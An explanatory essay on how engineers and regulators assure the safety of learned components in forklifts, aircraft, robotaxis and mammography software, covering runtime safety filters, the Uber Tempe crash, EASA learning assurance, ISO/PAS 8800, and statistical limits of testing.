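For example, a truck moving at 2 metres per second can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, and α is set to 1 per second. With a gap of 6 metres, the truck may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. At 4 metres it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 3 metres it must brake with at least half strength, and at 2 metres it must brake fully. If the network is already braking harder than the filter requires, the filter changes nothing. A larger α would let the truck get closer before the filter acted, but the filter would then intervene more sharply.

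In more complicated machines, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the requested one. Hobbs and colleagues report that the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers run their own programs on a swarm of small robots, uses such filters to prevent collisions. Its operators can't inspect every program, so they treat each one as a black box, much as a forklift maker would treat a neural network.

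The method also depends on finding a good h, which is easier for machines with simple dynamics, such as the Robotarium's robots or a truck on a flat floor. For machines with many interacting parts, the hardest step is finding a large region that the controller can always keep the machine inside, and the regions engineers can prove safe are often much smaller than necessary.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

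The F-16 fighter carries a run-time assurance system in which the pilot is the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), fitted from late 2014, continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now and compares that path with a terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

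In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times from another aircraft for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the student's aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Pilots could switch it off, and one said they probably would after a single false pull-up. In a 1995 study of how long the system should wait, pilots dived at the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

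Hobbs and colleagues also mention that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. If that figure means success in 98 of 100 dangerous dives, it falls in the range that IEC 61508 assigns to SIL 1, the lowest grade. That reliability greatly improves an unconscious pilot's chances of survival, but it would be weak protection against a learned controller that regularly flew at the ground.

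### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had Uber's experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from recorded data.

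The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
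| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

Two design choices made the predictions wrong. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was walking across the road. The designers also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

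The emergency response was also a design choice. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the system withheld braking for one second. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If, after that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the system's braking limits, the system sounded an alert and began to slow gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

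That left the operator, whom Uber treated as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before impact. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.

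Volvo had also fitted the car with a separate safety function that could have helped. Its factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize competing commands.

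Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems active, varying the woman's walking speed and direction. The automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But when Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

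The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's systems on, having moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, and removed the one-second delay.

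The crash supports the case for a separate safety function, since a fairly ordinary one would probably have saved the woman's life. It is weaker evidence for simplex in particular. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 38 metres to stop, so the switching rule would have triggered just under two seconds before impact. At that moment, Uber's software still predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane, so a switch that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive on. Volvo's system had its own radar and camera, but it also had to recognise a pedestrian. Whether a monitor can do that more dependably than the system it watches is a separate question.

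### Needless switching

The most common objection to a separate safety function is that it makes the machine worse at its job. To be sure of preventing harm, the function must be designed for worst-case conditions, and each one makes it more restrictive. The forklift's 2.6 metres is for a dry floor and a person standing still. If a wet floor halves the braking and the person is walking towards the truck at 1.6 metres per second, the truck needs about 11.5 metres. A truck that braked whenever anyone came within that distance would stop too often to move many pallets.

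Needless braking also reduces safety, because people disable or weaken a function that annoys them. The Auto GCAS developers therefore designed the system to act as late as possible. Uber's engineers were also concerned about false alarms, but they added a delay during which the system withheld braking even when the danger was real. After the crash, they found that removing the delay did not increase false alarms in tests at up to 25 miles per hour.

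Designers can reduce this loss of performance in several ways. A filter can slow the truck gradually. Calculating recovery paths during operation, as Auto GCAS does, avoids relying on a fixed region that is smaller than necessary. Better measurements also help, since a truck that can sense a wet floor doesn't have to drive as if every floor were wet.

Keeping the camera outside the safety function still unavoidably means giving up some speed wherever someone could step out in front of the truck. In the forklift example, someone steps out from between the racks 1.5 metres ahead. With a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds and a tenth of a second between checks, the truck can pass such gaps at no more than about 1.4 metres per second if the scanner and brakes alone have to guarantee that it stops in time. That is 30 per cent slower than the 2 metres per second it could do if the manufacturer trusted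 the camera to spot people early.

### Machines that cannot stop

Another objection is that some machines, such as aircraft in flight, have no safe state to fall back on. For many vehicles, a safe pattern of motion will do instead. Hobbs and colleagues describe fixed-wing aircraft that stay within reach of a clear circle where they can loiter, and spacecraft that stay within reach of a safe orbit. In an example from Slagel and colleagues, two drones approach head-on. The trusted controller moves one sideways without slowing it down, and returns control to the untrusted controller once they have passed. If the drones must stay 10 metres apart, can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, fly at up to 15 metres per second and check every tenth of a second, the manoeuvre must begin when they are 73 metres apart.

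These patterns keep an aircraft safe only for a limited time, because an aircraft circling safely must still land before it runs out of fuel. If landing depends on a learned component, the simple controller has only postponed the problem. A damaged aircraft that only an adaptive network can keep in the air, as in NASA's F-15 experiments, is a harder case, because there may be no simple controller that can fly it.

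Some learned components don't move anything, such as a network that reads breast scans. If it misses a tumour, the harm comes months later, and there is no shrinking gap that a switch could measure. Sha's sorting program was easy to protect because checking a sorted list is much simpler than sorting it, but checking that a scan shows no tumour is about as hard as reading the scan. A hospital can also send every scan to a radiologist, but the radiologist does the same difficult job, so the safety argument still doesn't rest on a simple verified function.

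## The case for extending the development process to data and training

A network that reads breast scans has no simpler function to fall back on, so any argument that it is safe has to be about the network itself. Aviation regulators and most standards committees believe their existing methods can support such an argument if developers extend them to data and training.

The case rests on industry's traditional way of controlling design mistakes in software, a planned process of requirements, reviews and tests, with records that let an outsider check each step. Aviation calls this development assurance and grades it from level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

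EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, applied the same idea to trained models in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, published in March 2024. It calls this learning assurance. Developers carry out planned checks to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements, works on new data and tolerates disturbances. The data are also controlled, because they now determine much of the behaviour that requirements and code used to determine. EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated" from the data and learning process behind it.

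### From a V to a W

The V-model has a single low point, where engineers write the code. A trained model has two. Training produces the weights, usually on powerful computers in an office. Engineers then have to turn those weights into a program that runs on a small chip in the machine. EASA puts a full round of checks between the two, which turns the V into a W:

1. Going down the first arm, engineers write requirements for the component, define its operational design domain, derive data requirements, and collect and check the data.
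2. At the first low point, they train the model.
3. Going up to the middle peak, they verify the trained model on test data it has never seen.
4. Going down again, they convert the model for the target chip.
5. Going up the last arm, they verify the converted model on that chip, then connect it to its sensors and check it against the requirements they started with.

The middle peak helps engineers find where an error came from. If the forklift's camera system misses a person in an image that the trained model handled correctly in the office, the fault lies in the conversion or the hardware. If the trained model missed the person too, the engineers need to go back to the data or the training.

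The top of the W is ordinary systems engineering, and the second low point is mostly ordinary software engineering. The new work is in between. In practice, developers repeat parts of it many times, since they usually have to go back for more data after a poor test result.

### Turning "detect people" into data requirements

For the warehouse forklift, the work starts with the conditions of use. The truck may have to drive through a dim cold store lit at only 20 lux. The camera system's operational design domain can be narrower than the truck's, and EASA allows this where a model performs well enough in only part of the wider domain. If the camera is dependable only above 50 lux, the truck has to drive slowly through the cold store regardless of the camera's output. The domain also includes properties of the images themselves, such as contrast and the blur that vibration causes. These conditions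 can depend on each other. A dim scene needs a longer exposure, which increases blur, so the engineers might accept 50 lux only at low speed.

The requirement to detect people must also specify a distance. Suppose someone stands half hidden between the racks while the truck approaches at 2 metres per second. The designers want it to slow to 1 metre per second by the time it is 0.8 metres away, which is its stopping distance at that speed. If the camera system needs half a second of images to confirm a person, the truck covers 1 metre in that time. It covers another 0.6 metres before the brakes take hold, and (2² − 1²)/(2 × 1) = 1.5 metres while slowing at 1 metre per second squared. The camera must therefore pick the person out from at least 1.0 + 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.9 metres. Testers can measure this distance, and it also determines what data the team needs, since photographs of people taken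 from 2 metres away would not be enough.

The engineers can then write requirements for what those people look like. One plausible set, with illustrative figures, is:

| Parameter | Bands that the data must cover | How the team records it |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Standing, walking, bending, crouching, lying | Two labellers choose a band independently |
| Clothing | High-visibility, dark, light, similar in colour to the racks | Labellers choose a band |
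| Occlusion | Up to 25%, 25–50% or 50–75% of the body hidden | Labellers outline the visible part and estimate the rest |
| Light | 50–100, 100–200, 200–500 or over 500 lux | A light meter reading is stored with each image |

These requirements don't cover people who are more than 75 per cent hidden, so those people need some other protection from the truck, such as a speed limit near gaps in the racks.

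The table gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations. EASA suggests this kind of division as one way to check that a data set is complete. Engineers split the space of possible inputs into boxes and count the images in each. If a box is empty, say the one for crouching people in dark clothes who are mostly hidden in dim light, the team knows what to photograph next. To confirm that testing is finished, EASA suggests a less demanding check, which requires the tests to cover all pairs of parameters. The table has only 95 pairs of bands, so far fewer tests are needed. But a test set can include dark clothes in dim light, dark clothes on a half-hidden person and a half-hidden person in dim light without ever including all three together, and the camera is probably most likely to fail when all three occur.

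The data must also be representative, that is, they must reflect how often each situation occurs. This can conflict with completeness. Suppose crouching people in dim light make up 1 per cent of encounters, and the camera misses 20 per cent of them but only 0.5 per cent of everyone else. Its overall miss rate in the warehouse is then about 0.7 per cent. If the team fills a tenth of the test set with these hard cases, the measured rate rises to about 2.5 per cent. The engineers can correct for this by weighting each case by its frequency in the warehouse, but only if they know that frequency. EASA lists the lack of reliable information about such distributions among the main difficulties in judging whether data are complete.

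The last data requirement is independence between three data sets, which EASA wants for training, comparing models during development and the final test. No data point in the final test may appear in the other two sets. Taken literally, this rule is too weak for video, because two frames recorded a tenth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. The forklift team would do better to keep whole warehouses, and the people in them, out of the training data.

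### Training, verification and the move to the truck

Before training, developers record the network's structure, loss function, starting weights and expected scores. EASA also wants evidence that developers can reproduce the training, and it does not yet accept models that keep learning in service.

Developers must also give a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model may do in service than it did in training. The classical bound depends on the number of training images, N, and on the VC dimension, d. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of models is, as the largest number of images that the family could label in every possible way. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is less than:

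√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

For a network with millions of weights, d can also be in the millions. If d is 1 million, the forklift team would need about 124 billion training images to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the gap is less than one percentage point. EASA concedes that bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

It offers an alternative bound, based on a large test set, that does not depend on the size of the network. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard inequality puts the true error rate at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, again with 95 per cent confidence. This is much better, but a margin of 1.2 points is still far too large if the camera may miss only one person in 10,000. Both bounds also assume that the images come from the same mix of conditions as the warehouse.

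At the middle peak of the W, developers measure the trained model's error rate on the test set. They also test its stability by adding sensor noise and other small disturbances, and its robustness by using rare cases, inputs from outside the operational design domain and images altered to cause errors. If the camera does badly on crouching people and the team adds more images of them to the training data, the test set has influenced the design and is a less independent check. EASA warns that the team may then need a new test set.

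Next, the engineers freeze the weights and convert the model. They might store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on the truck's chip. If the conversion changes the model's behaviour, they have to treat it as part of the learning process and verify the model again. On the truck, they rerun the test set, compare the results with those from the office, and measure how long the chip takes to process an image. A network that finds every person but takes a full second would break the 3.9-metre requirement, which allowed half a second. Finally, they review the verification itself, including whether the test data cover the whole operational design domain.

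### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Road vehicles have a similar framework. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, leaves random hardware faults and ordinary software faults to ISO 26262 and covers errors from the learned part. It defines a separate life cycle for data sets, from requirements and design to maintenance, and includes a safety analysis to find gaps in the data that could lead to harm. It also covers monitoring in service and approval after retraining.

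*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the framework to a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. Safety engineers first set an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles for the vehicle, then use the number of signs the car will pass to calculate the acceptable chance of missing each one. The car sees each sign in many video frames, so they turn this into requirements for single frames. The network must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and correctly report no sign in more than 99 per cent of frames without one.

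These figures only make sense together with the software that combines the frames. At ten frames a second, a false detection rate of 1 per cent would produce a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average. Suppose the car accepts a sign only if the network finds it in at least three of five frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the car misses about one sign in 860. But a muddy sign stays muddy from frame to frame, so errors can occur together. If they always do, the car misses one sign in 20. The single-frame requirement is the same in both cases, so the engineers also need evidence about how errors cluster.

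The next step turns the three safety requirements into one machine-learning requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines recall (the share of real signs that the network finds), precision (the share of its detections that are right) and how well its boxes fit the signs. A network can therefore reach 0.90 and still fail a safety requirement. One that finds 90 per cent of signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, scores 0.90 but misses twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows. Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, so they would need to rule out cases like this.

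The network must also maintain this score across levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obscuration and damage to the sign. One data requirement calls for samples of every viable combination. There are 1,728 combinations in total, and the original collection has 43 types of sign. Even one image of each type in each combination would take 74,304 images, and the example has about 52,000. Many combinations may not be viable, such as dense fog with strong glare, but someone has to decide which ones, and that decision affects what the network learns.

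The developers in the example also disclose other compromises. The images come from Germany although the car is for British roads, so the developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use. Heavy rain is scarce in the data, so they add synthetic rain with generative AI and check a random sample of the results. Signs warning about particular wild animals are too rare to balance, so the developers merge them into one class. Each choice is reasonable, and the written data requirements let an assessor challenge choices that they might otherwise never learn about.

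People who did not develop the network build the verification set and add difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light. The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The engineers then have to work out how much real fog that setting represents. If the car will meet thicker fog than that, they can improve the data or the design, or ask the vehicle's designers to keep the car off the road in those conditions.

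Hawkins also led the writing of AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning that the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each of which contributes a piece of the safety case:

1. Scoping: describe the system and its environment, and identify the safety requirements that the learned component must meet.
2. Safety requirements: translate these into performance and robustness requirements for the model, and justify the translation.
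3. Data management: write requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, then build the data sets and check them.
4. Model learning: train candidate models, log the design decisions, and choose one using internal test data.
5. Model verification: have independent people test that model on data that its developers haven't seen.
6. Deployment: integrate the model, test it in the full system, and show that the system can tolerate its remaining errors.

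The stop-sign example covers roughly the first five. The sixth matters just as much for the forklift, because failing to detect a person does no harm if the truck is already moving very slowly.

### The rules in late 2026

Aviation has come furthest towards binding rules. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

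Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation with nobody present during operation. Comments closed on 12 August.

The industry standard that should supply more of the detail is late. EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American standards bodies, are writing it together as ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, their joint committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives new target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information and use cases.

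General industry is waiting for ISO/IEC TS 22440, the specification that the draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires for Class II software. Part 3 of the specification, which contains examples, reached the committee-draft stage, and the Serbian standards institute's catalogue lists 11 April 2026 as the closing date for comments.

In September 2026, China's standards authority approved the start of an international project on AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. 王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, a Chinese state media report, quotes the researcher Li Bo, who says the project should turn general principles into measurable targets. Li gives a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems. IEC 61508 is ten times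 stricter even for SIL 1, its lowest grade, which requires a continuously operating function to fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. The two figures are comparable only if Li means dangerous failures, which the report doesn't specify.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which covers the forklift, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase better describes a network that keeps learning than one with frozen weights. A manufacturer could also argue that the forklift's camera only sets the speed and so does not ensure a safety function.

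The AI Act adds duties for learned safety components in products that need such outside assessment. The Act as adopted in 2024 set their start date as 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Good process and failure rates

The main objection to learning assurance is that nobody has shown that it leads to a known failure rate. Two teams could define the domain carefully, fill all 240 boxes, document every training run and produce much the same paperwork, yet one team's camera might miss one person in 50 and the other's one in 5,000. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) adds that EASA sets objectives but that no regulatory guidance specifies which tools and methods achieve them.

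In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report a related concern from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the draft ED-324 emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in input, and to show that the finished system meets them.

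Supporters of learning assurance can reply that the link between process and failure rate has always been largely a matter of judgement. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, warns that developing software to a given level does not imply any particular failure rate. IEC 61508 matches failure rates to techniques based on expert judgement, not on measurements of how often software built with those techniques fails. Rejecting learning assurance because it lacks a measured link would therefore also mean rejecting the process used to develop airliner software.

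I think this reply answers anyone who demands a proven rate only from learned components, but it doesn't show that the old judgement applies to those components too. Conventional development assurance has been used for decades, and investigators have traced very few airliner accidents to coding mistakes. Learning assurance has almost no such record. Some of the checks that made the old judgement reasonable, such as traceability and structural coverage, are also less informative for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

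Learning assurance includes measurement, so the two camps are closer than the objection suggests. EASA requires developers to feed the final test results into the aircraft's safety assessment, and the SAE International and EUROCAE slides describe the draft standard's approach as performance-based. An assessor has more reason to believe a test result of 995 people detected out of 1,000 if the records show where the images came from, who labelled them and that the developers never trained on them.

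For now, regulators trust the combination only with less critical functions. EASA, citing limited experience, will initially accept no learned component that contains items at level A or B, and the draft ED-324 also covers nothing above level C. The FAA started lower still, agreeing a means of compliance with Collins Aerospace for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins chose this level D function as a low-risk trial.

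## The case for judging learned systems by measured performance

Unlike the Collins network, robotaxis and breast-screening software already do work in which a mistake can kill someone. The best public evidence about them comes from researchers who count how often people come to harm while the system is in use and compare that with the harm done by whatever it replaces. This evidence draws little on development records.

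On this view, how engineers built the system hardly matters. Examiners license human drivers by watching them drive, and regulators approve medicines on trial results even when nobody fully understands how a drug works. Measurement also overcomes the main objection to learning assurance, because a large enough test will distinguish a good camera from a bad one even if their paperwork is the same. The evidence for safety must therefore come almost entirely from testing and validation.

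### Robotaxis and human drivers

The largest record belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars depend heavily on learned components. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars have driven little, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where they drive most. The counts below are derived from Waymo's published figures.

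| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, where a careful driver can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

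Waymo has an interest in these figures, so independent work is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. During the study period, robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the data comparable, the researchers read each robotaxi report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

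The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Of these, 736 were real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description. The researchers judged that 159 of those crashes might have led to a police report, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo car with no driver. Over about 50 million miles, the driverless Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

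Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes. Differences in where people and robotaxis drive could distort the combined figure, but weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there still gives a reduction of about 67 per cent.

Insurance claims provide similar evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, respectively, against drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety features.

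A quirk in one baseline could not easily explain all three results. On the surface streets of these cities, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Any comparison of robotaxis with human drivers can mislead, because the two may have driven in different conditions. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the new system at random.

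*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was interval cancer, breast cancer diagnosed between screenings after a scan seemed clear. There were 1.55 cases per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio is 0.88, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

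The study was designed only to test whether AI-supported reading was no worse, which the researchers had defined in advance as ruling out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 per cent. The upper limit of 18 per cent just meets that condition. An 18 per cent increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, and the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

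The higher percentage needs careful interpretation because cancers found at screening count in both its numerator and its denominator. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have done harm, and the trial's two-year outcome can't distinguish between these cases.

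The trial is still good evidence that hospitals can use this system without missing many more cancers. But it tested the AI and the radiologists together, so it doesn't show how well the AI would do alone.

### What zero failures can show

Both comparisons depend on the harm being fairly common. Safety standards set much lower limits on how often harm may occur, and a system that exceeds those limits may still get through its tests without a single failure.

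Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability of no failures in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which a clean record would still happen one time in 20:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely. The same rule works for separate trials, such as encounters between a truck and a person, because (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

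The table applies the rule to the IEC 61508 failure rates for functions that operate continuously or often, and to two other limits. 王 quotes the limit for automated driving from Li Bo.

| Maximum rate per hour | Where it applies | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Automated driving, according to Li | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years |
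| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2, performance level d | 3 million | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,200 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic failures in airliners | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test for 10⁻⁷ grows from 30 million hours to 47 million.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Neither paper was about machine learning, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose failure rate people try to establish by running it and waiting for failures.

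*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

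Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, 271 million miles. It still does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's mileage, so one or two crashes either way could decide whether a difference was significant.

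Measurement therefore works best when a learned system replaces something fairly dangerous. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have driven about 11 million hours, roughly a third of what the rule requires to show a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is plenty to compare them with human drivers, who have a serious crash about once in 200,000 hours on these streets, but far too little for a component that replaced part of an airliner's flight controls.

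The forklift falls in between. Its person detection must reach performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so the manufacturer would need 3 million hours without one. Five hundred trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, could log that many in one year. But hours in an empty aisle test the detection very little, because the camera can miss a person only when one is there.

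### Software updates

The 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same for all n hours, but Waymo keeps changing its cars' software, and its published figures combine every version since driverless service began. Waymo replies that researchers also pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group.

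How much a month of driving can show about safety depends on the type of harm. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and its fleet averaged about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If one software version ran on the whole fleet for a month, it would have about 11 injury crashes on average, compared with 63 for human drivers over the same distance. That would be clear evidence that the version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But even if it had no serious crashes that month, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21.

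The mammography trial has the same problem. It used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial program. Version 2.1 became available to hospitals in December 2024, about 13 months before Gommers and colleagues published their results on interval cancers.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version of a model on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. The new version performed better overall. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, it gave the highest risk score to 689, compared with 642 for the old version.

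However, the update raised the scores of some cancers and lowered those of others. Eleven of the 737 lost their top score, including three that both radiologists had rated at least moderately suspicious. Among 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it. If a hospital assigned a second reader only to scans with the top score, some women with cancer would lose a second reading after the update and others would gain one.

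A hospital can easily check an update by rerunning old scans, because it already knows which women developed cancer. Checking a robotaxi update against old recordings is harder. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car behind would have reacted differently, and that reaction isn't in the recording.

A model that keeps learning in service never stays fixed long enough for the rule to apply. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the behaviour of such a model gradually drifts from what its developers tested.

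### New places and conditions

A measured rate applies only to the conditions of the measurement. On the streets where Waymo drives, human drivers' rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so moving a fleet from one city to the other could change its crash rate even if its software stayed the same. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow.

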